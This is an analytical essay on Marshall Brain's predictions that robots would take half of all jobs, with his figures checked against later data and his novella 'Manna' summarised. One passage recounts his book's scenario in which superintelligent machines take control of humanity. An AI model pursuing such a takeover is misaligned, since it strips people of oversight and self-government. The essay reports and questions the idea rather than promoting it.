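# Marshall Brain's "Robotic Nation" and the warning that robots would take half of all jobs

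## Who Marshall Brain was and what "Robotic Nation" predicted

Marshall Brain (1961–2024) was an American computer scientist, writer and businessman who founded HowStuffWorks, a website that explains machines and other everyday things in plain language. According to Crooks's *Remembering Marshall Brain, Founder of HowStuffWorks*, Brain earned degrees in electrical engineering and computer science, taught computing at North Carolina State University from 1986 to 1992, wrote programming manuals, and started the website as a hobby in 1998. He sold it in 2002, and Discovery Communications bought it in 2007 for $250 million. He also presented two television series on how factories make things. His last post was professor and director of North Carolina State's Engineering Entrepreneurs Program, according to the university's *Remembering Marshall Brain* (2024).

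From 2003 Brain wrote about technological unemployment, the lasting loss of work because machines do it more cheaply than people. He published three linked essays on his own website. "Robotic Nation" contains the forecast. "Robots in 2015" covers which jobs he expected to go first and why he thought the people who lost them would not find work building robots. "Robotic Freedom" proposes a yearly payment to every citizen. His novella "Manna", from the same year, presents the argument as a story. On 25 October 2008 he spoke in San Jose at the Singularity Summit, a conference on machines more intelligent than people. The conference announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), billed him as the author of "Robotic Nation". His book "The Second Intelligent Species" followed in 2015.

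### Five machines in one day

In *Robotic Nation*, Brain starts from a single day when he drew cash from an ATM, bought gas from an automated pump, used self-checkout lines at a warehouse club and a Home Depot, and ordered a family meal from a kiosk in the play area of a McDonald's. He liked the kiosk. Because it was quick and cut the restaurant's costs, he expected such machines to spread and to eliminate jobs "in massive numbers".

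The economy gave Brain a second reason to write. The recession of 2001 had ended, but employers were not hiring, and newspapers were calling this a "jobless recovery". Brain blamed automation. An early text of *Robotic Nation*, which a reader copied to a mailing list, has no section on the jobless recovery, so he seems to have added that argument after first publication.

The essay quickly found readers. It was online by 24 July 2003, when Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers, ran a thread about it, *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003), that drew more than 1,400 comments. The next spring, Brain's blog post *Robots in the factory* (2004) quoted a U.S. News article that called the essay an "influential online manifesto".

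Others had made similar predictions before Brain. Salon's profile of him, *Welcome to the machine?*, grouped him with Jeremy Rifkin, who wrote *The End of Work* (1995), the computer scientist Bill Joy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec's prediction was the closest to Brain's. In a review of Moravec's book *Robot*, WIRED (1998) summarized a future in which machines end work within a few decades, with the crucial transition around 2030. Brain used roughly the same date and added an industry-by-industry count of the jobs and a timeline.

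### From Moore's law to 2055

The forecast rests on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Brain extended it to computing power, memory and disk capacity, with a doubling every 18 to 24 months. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold gain takes 15 to 20 years at that pace. His evidence was Intel's processors, which went from 2,300 transistors running at 108 kilohertz in 1971 to 42 million at 1.5 gigahertz in 2000. Because faster clocks and extra transistors compound, he put the actual gain between 1982 and 2002 at ten thousandfold.

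Extending the trend, Brain predicted that a $500 machine in 2020, the kind children would play video games on, would perform 10 trillion operations a second. It would have a terabyte of memory and one or two petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of storage. Only the faster, ten-thousandfold rate produces that speed, since a thousandfold gain on a 1.5-gigahertz chip that does one operation per clock cycle comes to about 1.5 trillion operations a second.

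For the two decades after 2020, Brain switched to the thousandfold rate. He put a human brain's capacity at one quadrillion (a thousand trillion) operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it around 2040. But a thousand times 10 trillion is 10 quadrillion, ten times what he thought a brain could do. Matching the brain takes a hundredfold gain, or a little under seven doublings, which by his own numbers would come between 2030 and 2033. In the *Robotic Nation FAQ*, Brain gave the range as 2030 to 2040.

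The estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain. One Slashdot reader multiplied 20 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got four quadrillion calculations a second. If computing power doubles steadily, a fourfold error shifts the forecast by only two doublings, or three to four years. The forecast could still fail badly if faster computers don't lead to capable robots.

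Brain recognized that robots could not yet look at a scene and pick out the objects in it, which they would need to do to clean a bathroom or drive a car. He expected Moore's law to supply the processing power within 20 to 30 years and researchers to make "significant progress" on the algorithms within 20. Once robots could see, he expected walking around and handling objects to become easy almost at once. He compared robot vision to the Wright brothers' first flight, which came 44 years before supersonic flight. He estimated that vision alone would let robots replace about five million cleaners, five million building workers, more than ten million people in stores, and every taxi, bus and truck driver.

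Moravec was more pessimistic that summer about near-term progress. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) wrote that engineers could already build bodies adequate for manual work, but that minds able to run a household servant had stayed "frustratingly out of reach".

With vision solved, Brain's calendar runs quickly:

- By 2025 the first machines that see, hear, move and handle objects about as well as people leave the laboratory for the market.
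- Around 2030 a humanoid robot, one with roughly human shape so that it can use stairs, escalators and driver's seats, costs about $10,000 and goes to work in fast food and cleaning.
- The first fully robotic fast-food restaurant opens in 2031, and by 2040 most restaurants are like it.
- In 2055 more than half of the American workforce is unemployed, and the number is still rising.

The last date varies. In the FAQ, robots take half of all jobs within "just a decade or two" of 2030, which could mean 2040. Brain later held to his timeline in *The Second Intelligent Species*, where he still wrote of "a 2040 timeframe" for conscious computers.

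### Two of his sums

Brain thought employers would buy robots almost automatically. In his example, a $10,000 robot replaces three employees who each work six hours a day, and the owner recovers the price in four months. His arithmetic holds at $5.15 an hour, the federal minimum wage in 2003. Those 18 hours of work cost $92.70 a day, so the robot pays for itself in 108 working days, which is about three and a half months if the business opens every day and five months if it opens five days a week. He left out repairs, power and supervision, but the savings are large enough to leave room for them. Even a robot that replaced only one of the three employees would pay for itself in under eleven months. The whole calculation depends on the robot being able to do the job.

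His count of lost jobs is weaker. He started with the 114 million employees in census figures for 2000 and subtracted nearly all the jobs in four industries and many in a fifth: 6 million in construction, 16 million in manufacturing, 3 million in transportation, 15 million in wholesale and retail, and 10 million in hotels and restaurants. These add up to 50 million. Brain wrote "over 50 million" and concluded that robots would hold more than half of the nation's jobs, but 50 million is 44 percent of 114 million.

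The base is also too small. The census count omits most government workers and the self-employed. With them included, about 137 million Americans had work in 2000, so his 50 million jobs come to a little over 36 percent. Brain called his count conservative, and it does leave out the offices, hospitals and schools where he elsewhere predicted robots would also take jobs, though he never estimated how many. He first wrote that the robotic future would be twice as bad as the Great Depression, when unemployment reached 25 percent, "and it will be permanent". In the later version, he softened this to "the potential for 50% unemployment".

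### The dated predictions against the record

Most of Brain's predictions are for 2030 or later, so nobody can judge all of them yet. But he gave earlier dates for several, and the one about computing speed was almost exactly right. Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020 for $499.

| | Home computer around 2002, by Brain's figures | Brain's forecast for 2020 | PlayStation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
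| Operations a second | about 1.5 billion | 10 trillion | 10.3 trillion |
| Memory | 128 megabytes | 1 terabyte | 16 gigabytes |
| Storage | 250 gigabytes | 1 to 2 petabytes | 825 gigabytes |

Memory fell short by a factor of about 60 and storage by more than a thousand. Part of the storage gap exists because the console used a faster, more expensive drive, but even the largest hard disks of 2020 held only around 18 terabytes. Computers reached the speed Brain predicted, but not in the way he described. Rising clock rates were half of his argument, and they stalled at a few gigahertz soon after he wrote. Chipmakers gained further speed by running thousands of small arithmetic units in parallel.

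Whether a $1,000 device has caught up with his figure for the brain depends on what counts as an operation. Nvidia rates its RTX 5080 graphics card, which came out in January 2025 at $999, at about 1.8 quadrillion operations a second using the coarse four-bit arithmetic that AI programs can use, and at about 56 trillion a second using the 32-bit arithmetic in the table. By the four-bit count, the device arrived 15 years earlier than Brain predicted.

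Brain's predictions about particular jobs were much less accurate. He expected airline pilots to be replaced first. In *Robots in 2015*, he imagined one airline automating its cockpits in 2015 and undercutting its rivals on price, which would force the others to follow and put the 66,000 members of the pilots' union out of work within a few years. No airline has done this. His argument considered only competition and left out regulation, but American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner.

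"Robotic Nation" predicted that stores would begin to change in the same year. A large retailer would tag every shelf and product and use robots to restock around the clock, and competition would spread the system through the industry in about five years, putting ten million people out of work. Brain (2003) predicted in *Relax, Wage Slaves*, a newspaper commentary published that October, that a large Wal-Mart would go from 650 employees to 20 or fewer. People still stock the shelves. In an early version of *Robots in 2015*, Brain wrote more firmly that retailers would be "well into their deployment" of the robots by 2015, but he later cut that sentence. He also cut from "Robotic Nation" a prediction that by 2008 customers would order every fast-food meal from a kiosk or a screen in the table. Ordering kiosks did become common, roughly a decade late, but restaurants use them alongside the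 counter and the drive-through.

Self-checkout is the retail prediction that came closest to coming true. Brain expected it in every big store by 2015, and most large chains had it by then or soon after. He also expected it to cause layoffs, which was already in doubt when he wrote. One employee could watch about four machines, and a machine paid for itself in about a year, yet Greg Buzek, a consultant to retailers, told Salon that the supermarket chain Kroger had installed some 5,000 of them without displacing any workers. Kroger had moved cashiers to the deli and the bakery, where they could influence what people bought. The cashiers' union, which disliked the machines, conceded that its members had not lost jobs to them so far.

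Driverless taxis arrived before 2030, when Brain expected the main wave of robots replacing workers to begin. He gave no year for robot taxis, but he expected vision algorithms to take until about 2023. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers without a driver in 14 cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 357,000 a week.

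The fleet is still small. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates by city, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The city minimums add up to about 3,600 vehicles, compared with the three million transportation jobs in Brain's count. Hubbard adds that the vehicles drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

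### Humanoid robots in 2026

A humanoid robot now costs close to what Brain predicted. Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO, a household robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. That is twice Brain's $10,000, but consumer prices have risen by about four-fifths since 2003. If he meant 2003 dollars, his figure is about $18,000 today, and NEO has nearly reached it four years ahead of his schedule. His payback calculation also still holds. At the current federal minimum wage of $7.25, his three employees cost $130.50 a day, so a $20,000 robot that did their work would pay for itself in five months. Renting the robot for a month costs less than four days of their wages.

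1X's home robot NEO cannot do workers' jobs on its own. A human operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, as the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in October in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), so it saves no wages. In the Chinese article *机器人进家门？*, 辰聪 (2026) reports that 1X took 10,000 orders in five days in October 2025, but that deliveries slipped from 2026 into early 2027. The same article describes the first household contest at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, where robots gouged the casings of wardrobes and washing machines and one tore off a door handle. NEO's new hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can take on everyday chores.

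Factories are easier for robots because the bins, positions and rhythm never change. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, an earlier robot from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in an 11-month trial. Its successor now works about 16 hours a day, close to the 18 that Brain had in mind. On a Siemens line in Nanjing, another humanoid moves a 23-kilogram bin every 120 seconds and succeeds more than 94 percent of the time. These numbers also come from 辰聪. The robots are doing real work, but at 30 bins an hour, a 94 percent success rate means nearly two failures every hour, so they are still far from machines that an owner could leave to mop floors alone all night.

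Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast from a low base. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. 辰聪 reports that China's industry ministry put Chinese production at over 40,000 in the first half alone and perhaps 100,000 for the year, so either the counts disagree or many robots have left the factory without reaching a customer. Most of those in use are for research, display or early factory and warehouse work, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). If all 100,000 replaced three people each, they would take 300,000 jobs, or 0.6 percent of Brain's 50 million.

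### The order came out reversed

Brain expected machines to take physical service work first. The robots he imagined for 2025 could not think creatively, "but that did not matter", because mopping and flipping burgers did not require creativity. He listed programming and engineering as jobs lost to India, where the work cost a tenth as much, and hardly considered that a computer might do them. But while humanoid robots were still damaging furniture, AI systems learned to write prose and working software.

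His critics were also wrong about the order in which jobs would be automated. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, told Salon that people who work with words, numbers and images, such as engineers, designers and lawyers, would have the safe, well-paid jobs. Moravec said that writing articles and books about robots would remain human work, although five years earlier, in the book WIRED reviewed, he had listed writing software among the chores machines would take over.

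One likely cause is a shortage of training data, which Brain did not consider. Programs that produce text learned from the enormous amount of text and code already online, but no comparable record exists of how people use their hands. Nie Kaixuan, who runs a Chinese robotics-software company, estimated in 辰聪's article that at the present rate it would take more than a century to collect enough data to train a robot for ordinary homes. NEO's remote operators partly address this shortage, since 1X gains another training example every time one of them takes over a chore.

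## Would new jobs replace the lost ones?

Losing half of today's jobs would not by itself leave half of the workforce idle. Tractors and computers destroyed jobs too, and most of the people who lost them found others. To predict lasting unemployment, Brain also had to show that this time nothing would replace the lost work. In *Robots in 2015*, Brain argued for this in four steps:

- Robots enter retail, restaurants, construction and transportation at about the same time, so people who lose a job in one industry cannot move to another.
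- The first company to automate can charge less, and its competitors have to follow or close.
- Robots assemble and repair the new robots, companies order them online without salespeople, and the programming and engineering jobs go to countries with lower wages.
- If the economy could create better jobs for people at Wal-Mart and McDonald's, it would be doing so already.

Whether new jobs could replace the lost ones depends largely on how fast the losses come. Brain accepted that the economy could absorb the airline pilots, but not ten million store workers over five years while other industries were also laying people off. Ten million over five years is about 167,000 a month. His full 50 million comes to 417,000 a month over ten years, or 208,000 over twenty. According to an article he quoted, the economy also needed another 100,000 jobs a month to keep up with population growth. American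 employers added roughly 250,000 jobs a month in the boom of the late 1990s. Replacing the 50 million jobs over twenty years would therefore require somewhat faster growth than in that boom, sustained for two decades, and replacing them over ten years would require about twice the boom's rate.

Brain's account of the robot industry mixes jobs lost to robots with jobs that moved abroad, which still exist. He also looked for new work mainly inside the robot industry, but most of the ditch diggers whom backhoes replaced did not go on to build backhoes. Cheaper digging left builders and their customers with money to spend on other things, and supplying those things created work. Techdirt's *Are We All Destined To Lose Our Jobs To Machines?*, a blog post from September 2003, similarly objected that automation takes over tedious tasks and opens up more fulfilling ones.

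The last step of Brain's argument is the weakest, because new kinds of work often depend on technology that does not exist yet. Their absence today does not show that they will never appear. Brain gave two counterexamples in the same essay when he noted that the first web browser was only ten years old and that the Model T had led to millions of jobs. A farmhand in 1900 could have used Brain's reasoning to conclude that well-paid work in car factories was impossible, since nobody was offering him any. Brain's own company was a website, and the job of running one did not exist in 1990.

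### What would be different this time

Brain gave a better argument in the *Robotic Nation FAQ*, which listed four differences between robots and earlier machines. No single technology had ever threatened half of the labor force. The industries that made earlier machines hired many displaced workers, but the robot industry would hire very few. Earlier machines were tools that needed people to operate them, whereas robots would be a "second intelligent species", his name for machines that match human abilities and so compete with people for jobs. And productivity gains no longer led to higher wages and shorter hours, because most of the money went to the wealthy.

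Job losses on this scale are less new than Brain thought. Most Americans once worked on farms, and fewer than two in a hundred do now, though that change took well over a century. The main difference from past automation is his idea that robots would be a second intelligent species. If robots can learn any new job as well as people and do it more cheaply, they will take the new jobs along with the old ones, however many the economy creates. Otherwise, new jobs will probably replace the lost ones, as they did after tractors and backhoes.

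Brain was also less certain in the FAQ than in the essay, where he warned that displaced workers would have "nowhere else" to go. In the FAQ he allowed that the economy might invent new jobs for all 50 million, though not instantly, and that such upheavals usually resolve in the long run. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it predicts a long depression rather than permanent unemployment.

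Some readers told Brain that falling prices would make up for lost wages. He replied that a good part of the savings would go to shareholders, and that a loaf of bread costing 25 cents less is no help to someone with no money. He was right about the bread, but his point about shareholders conflicts with his own account of how automation spreads, in which the first company to automate undercuts its competitors, so they copy it. Once they have all automated, the same competition pushes prices down toward the new, lower cost. Brain himself expected the public to get over the pilots' misfortune "because ticket prices will go down".

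Brain cited the jobless recovery after 2001 as evidence that the change had begun. The newspaper articles he listed in the FAQ describe rising productivity and 2.7 million lost jobs, but one attributes many of the losses to work moving to low-wage countries such as China, and another points to weak demand. He thought growth might still reverse the trend for a while, but wrote that about ten years later there would be "growing unemployment that we cannot stop".

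### The Singularity Summit talk

Brain presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in October 2008, about six weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, reported that he named McDonald's waitresses, Wal-Mart shop assistants, drivers, construction workers and teachers. Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, reported his figure of 50 million lost jobs and quoted his explanation: "We're in the process of creating the second intelligent species."

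Brain described his remedies briefly. According to *Automation and the End of Capitalism* (der Augenblick, 2009), he wanted to spread the benefits of productivity to everyone, break up the concentration of wealth, raise pay and shorten the work week. The week would fall from 40 hours to 30, then to three days and later two, until people were "perpetually on vacation". der Augenblick approvingly called this communism, a label Brain had rejected in his FAQ.

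In 2003 Brain argued that a 20-hour week would not arrive by itself, because employers have no reason to shorten hours when millions of people are looking for work. Someone would have to impose it. If half of the work disappeared and everyone shared the rest, hours would fall by half, and hourly pay would have to double to keep incomes level. In Brain's own payback calculation, doubling the pay of the three employees would cut the time a robot takes to pay for itself from 108 working days to 54. Higher pay would therefore speed up the replacement of workers unless the money came from somewhere other than employers.

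The talk angered many libertarians in the audience, according to *The Implications Of An Increasingly Automated Economy*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The IEET was not neutral, since Brain was one of its fellows. Its director, the sociologist James Hughes, defended him two days after the talk and quoted his critics at length. Hughes (2008) reported in *Libertopian Doublethink on the Singularity* that Kevin Dick thought economic history contradicts the idea that machines leave fewer jobs suitable for humans, and said Brain did not understand economics. Jason Pratt objected to the proposed remedies of shorter hours and longer unemployment benefits. He compared them to Progressive-era reforms such as the 40-hour week and child labor laws, which he considered unnecessary, and he expected government help to make the next challenge harder.

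Peter Diamandis, another speaker, accepted that wealth would become concentrated but welcomed this, because he thought a few rich people would give money away more efficiently and pay for innovation.

Hughes replied that the critics were inconsistent because they expected machines to bring a break in history so deep that nobody could predict what followed, yet were sure the labor market would keep working as before. He asked which jobs they thought people would do better than the machines. It was a fair question, but if the outcome can't be predicted, estimates of how many jobs would be lost are unreliable too.

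### Comparative advantage and a 20-cent wage

Patri Friedman, a libertarian activist, wrote that Brain's claims were "trivially refuted by Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage". Under this principle, named for the economist David Ricardo, two parties gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up the least other output, even when one of them is better at everything.

An online essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives an example in which a person and an AI both gain from trade, although the AI is far better at both tasks. The person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person spends 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers instead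 of the 20 needed to make the video.

The person's work is also worth little by the same numbers. The AI could turn 10,000 joules into 2,000 hamburgers, so a person who could sell that energy would be much better off selling it than working with it.

Suppose a robot costs $1 an hour and cleans ten hotel rooms in that time, or 10 cents a room. A hotel will pay a person no more than that per room, so someone who cleans two rooms an hour can earn at most 20 cents an hour. In general, the highest possible hourly wage is the robot's hourly cost multiplied by the person's output and divided by the robot's output. A cost of about $1 an hour is plausible. 1X's home robot rents for $499 a month, or about $1.04 an hour if it works 16 hours a day, although that excludes the cost of the human operator it still needs.

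Friedman was therefore right that work would remain, but a person cannot live on 20 cents an hour. With a minimum wage of $7.25, the hotel could not legally offer the job, and the cleaner would be unemployed. The 20-cent figure also assumes that hiring a person adds no other costs. If training, supervising and insuring a cleaner costs more than 20 cents an hour, the hotel gains nothing from hiring one. Hughes borrowed a comparison from the researcher Anders Sandberg, that people do not trade with ants. Ricardo himself came to accept that machinery could harm workers, and he added a chapter arguing this to the 1821 edition of his main work.

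The calculation does not apply where customers want a person, as they may at a concert or in a nursing home. Brain thought this exception was small because people had accepted ATMs and automated gas pumps so readily. The calculation also assumes that companies can keep adding robots at $1 an hour. If robots are so scarce that other businesses will pay $100 for an hour of their time, cleaning a room by robot costs $10, and a person who cleans two rooms an hour can earn up to $20 an hour.

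A scarcity of robots would be profitable for their makers, who would build more until the price fell, unless a shortage of chips, electricity or materials stopped them. If robots built robots, as Brain claimed they would, the effect on robot prices would therefore matter more than the loss of factory jobs.

Economists have modeled this limit. In 1998 Robin Hanson of George Mason University worked out how the economy would grow if machines became complete substitutes for human labor. According to the summary of his results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), it could grow ten times as fast or more. In Hanson's model wages rise at first, while computers mostly help people do their jobs, but can later fall as fast as the price of computers. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power expands, wages approach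 the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, and labor's share of national income approaches zero.

### Jobs after 2008

Hughes proposed a test. If job growth after the 2008 recession was as weak as it had been from 2002 to 2005, that would be a clue that companies were finding automation more profitable than hiring.

At first, the job figures were consistent with Brain's prediction. American employers cut almost nine million jobs between January 2008 and February 2010, and employment did not regain its old peak until May 2014. That took more than six years, compared with four after the 2001 recession. But by the end of 2019 employers had added about 22 million jobs since the low point, and unemployment had fallen from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, the lowest in fifty years. Brain had expected unstoppable unemployment from about 2013, yet the average rate fell every year from 2011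 to 2019. The slow recovery was weak evidence for his prediction, because a banking crisis can hold back hiring even without automation. The long expansion is better evidence against his claim that automation was already eliminating jobs faster than new ones were created.

The latest figures show no mass unemployment either. In November 2026, 4.0 percent of the American labor force was unemployed, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate fell partly because fewer people are working or looking for work. Rainey (2026) pointed out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by a million over the year.

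The number of discouraged workers fell by 120,000 in November, to 328,000, and the number of people outside the labor force who want a job fell by 547,000. If robots were driving people to give up looking for work, the number of discouraged workers should be rising.

Job growth is still slow, averaging 71,000 a month in 2026, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker explained that with almost no net immigration, even the latest three-month average of 47,000 is enough to keep unemployment from rising. In November, leisure businesses such as hotels and restaurants lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing lost 13,000, and retail lost 6,000. All of these industries are on Brain's list. But Rainey reports that manufacturing, helped by investment in AI, gained 13,000 jobs and construction 8,000. The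 bureau considers the changes in every major industry small. Pay fits Brain's complaints better, because hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide losses in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in the records of the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks.

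Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose about 6 percent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

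Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

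Other research is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment, and a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. It also cites a study of freelance work after ChatGPT's release, which found that demand for skills the chatbot could replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24 percent.

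*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attribute most of young people's difficulties to a cooling economy and a mismatch of skills. The paper also cites data from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30 percent of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026, so beginners are competing with experienced workers as well as with software.

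If AI is responsible for the gap, it has first affected beginners in office jobs, and it has done so by reducing new openings rather than through the mass layoffs Brain described. This evidence does not directly test his central claim, which is about machines that can do nearly any job cheaply, because employers cannot buy such machines yet.

### From unemployment to irrelevance

In his 2015 book, subtitled *How Humans Will Become as Irrelevant as Cockroaches*, Brain took the idea of a second intelligent species well beyond the job market. In the second chapter, *The Rise of the Second Intelligent Species*, he predicted that a company or university would one day present a conscious machine at a press conference, perhaps in 5 years, perhaps in 30. He considered this certain because, he argued, the human brain proves that matter can be conscious, and engineers will eventually copy it or find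 another method. The human brain does show that intelligence is possible, but it does not show that silicon can be conscious or when anyone will build a conscious machine.

Brain gave three reasons why people would then become irrelevant. The machine could draw on everything on the internet, copy itself a million times without each copy needing 20 years to grow up, and improve with each generation of hardware. It could also experiment on copies of its own brain, which would speed up the next improvement. The first version would be about equal to a person. The second would see people as we see chimpanzees, the third as we see birds or squirrels, and the fourth as we see cockroaches.

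Brain expected the machines to develop a strict ethical system, take control humanely, and repair the damage people had done to the planet. He did not expect them to exterminate people, although he pointed out that people kill cockroaches without a second thought. A machine that cares for people does not regard them as cockroaches, so the comparison can only be about intelligence.

The book also weakens his economic argument. Brain wrote that a conscious machine would soon expect the same rights as a human. Friedman had made nearly the same point against him in 2008, joking that a robot smart enough to do the chores would be smart enough to demand an income. A robot with rights could refuse to work or ask for wages, so an employer could no longer replace three people with a single payment of $10,000. Brain's forecast of mass unemployment works better with machines that are not conscious,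 and none of his own examples, from self-checkout lines to self-driving cars, is conscious.

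## The two societies in "Manna"

The first robot to take jobs in "Manna" is a PC in the back corner of a hamburger restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, running a program that manages the staff. The chain, Burger-G, commissions the program because some of its restaurants are clean and quick while others are chaotic, and one bad visit can put a customer off the whole chain. An older copy of the story dates the installation to May 17, 2010, and the later web text omits the year.

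The Manna software uses customer counts from the cash registers to predict when the trash cans will fill up and the restrooms will need cleaning. The time clock shows who is at work, and customers report problems by pressing help buttons in the restrooms and on the trash cans. The program uses this information to keep a list of hundreds of tasks, which it assigns to employees one at a time through headsets that also track their locations.

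The Manna program splits every task into small steps. To clean a restroom, an employee called Jane puts out a wet-floor cone, props the door open, then fetches the bucket and mop. After each step she says "OK" into her headset and hears the next one. Another employee then inspects the room and reports anything she missed. Brain thought a lack of vision was holding robots back, but the program doesn't need vision because the staff do the looking.

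Software therefore replaces the managers before any robot replaces a worker. Burger-G cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, about three per restaurant, and saves nearly $100 million a year, or about $33,000 per position. Tighter staffing and faster work among the remaining employees save another $150 million, more than the management cuts do, and competitors have to copy the chain.

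The narrator, Jacob, is 15 and works at the restaurant when the system arrives. He rather likes it because it never yells and he doesn't have to think. His father, an airline pilot, tells him he has become "a piece of a robot".

Later versions do more, as Brain describes in the second chapter:

- Version 2.0 can telephone and email. It reminds employees of their shifts, replaces anyone who fails to appear and calls in more people when the restaurant is busy.
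- Version 3.0 can fire people. A man who is late for the third time works normally for half an hour, until Manna sends him to the back of the store, where a guard is waiting with the papers.
- Version 4.0 hires contractors, trading bids with other companies' Manna systems in under ten seconds. It also enforces task times. An employee who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a job hears that the industry average is 3 minutes 30, and anyone who lags consistently loses the job.

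The last rule gets stricter by itself because the average comes from the workers' own times. Firing the slowest workers lowers that average, so people who used to keep up fall behind.

Robots begin to take over the work more than a decade after Manna is first installed. In the third chapter, a chip company sells a vision module that performs 10 quadrillion operations a second for $8,000, and within two years Burger-G is testing a restaurant without staff. Manna gives the robots the instructions it used to give people. Six of the $999 graphics cards from 2025 would match the module for about $6,000 if four-bit operations are counted, but no such wave of robots has followed.

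### The blacklist and the minimum wage

The Manna systems at different companies exchange performance records. When someone applies for a job, the new employer's system can look up how punctual, fast and tidy they were in their last job, and a bad record makes it nearly impossible to get hired. The software also has power over people's free time, because an employee who refuses too many calls to come in within ten minutes gets fired, and then nobody else will hire them.

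Brain argues that pay then falls to the legal minimum, because every employer offers the same and the only choice is "minimum wage or zero". But records that identify slow workers also identify fast ones, so a restaurant would gain by offering the best people in town fifty cents more. Pay stays at the minimum only if companies agree not to compete for staff, or if good workers are so plentiful that they don't need to.

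Brain relies on the second condition. Dismissed managers, office workers whose jobs went overseas and cashiers replaced by machines are looking for work. Manna also makes experience nearly worthless, since anyone who can follow a spoken instruction can do the job. That would hold pay down even without a blacklist, so the blacklist explains why people obey better than it explains what they earn. The minimum wage makes the blacklist harsher, because a slow worker can't legally offer to work for less, and employers therefore have no reason to take the risk.

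American pay has not followed this path so far. About 1 percent of hourly workers earned the federal minimum wage or less in 2024, compared with about 3 percent in 2003. Part of the drop happened because many states raised their own minimums, while the federal one has not changed since 2009.

### Terrafoam

Jacob becomes a teacher and then a school administrator, which keeps him in work longer than most people. One Friday Manna fires him. The network already has his bank balance and data showing that he has no prospects and nobody to take him in, so two robots walk him out of the building and onto a bus.

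The bus goes to a welfare dormitory made of terrafoam, a cheap building material of foamed and fired clay. Brain describes each dormitory as a windowless brown cube, 417 feet on each edge. Residents sleep in rooms of 5 by 10 feet. A cube holds 76,800 people, and the government is adding bunk beds to double that. At the higher density, 200 million people would need about 1,300 cubes on 12.5 square miles, so Brain is right that they would fit on less than 20 square miles.

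The food is acceptable and residents may go for walks, but only up to an invisible boundary. Robots there politely turn them back, blaming construction work or a rabid dog. Anyone who keeps going gets an injection and wakes up in bed. Riots are impossible because cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space and the police are robots. Elections continue, but only candidates the rich support appear on the ballot.

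Brain doesn't explain how companies like Burger-G keep selling hamburgers to a population without wages, though a character later mentions that the American economy has shrunk. It is also unclear why the rich go on feeding people they no longer need. Some residents suspect that the government is putting contraceptives in the river.

### The Australia Project and its sums

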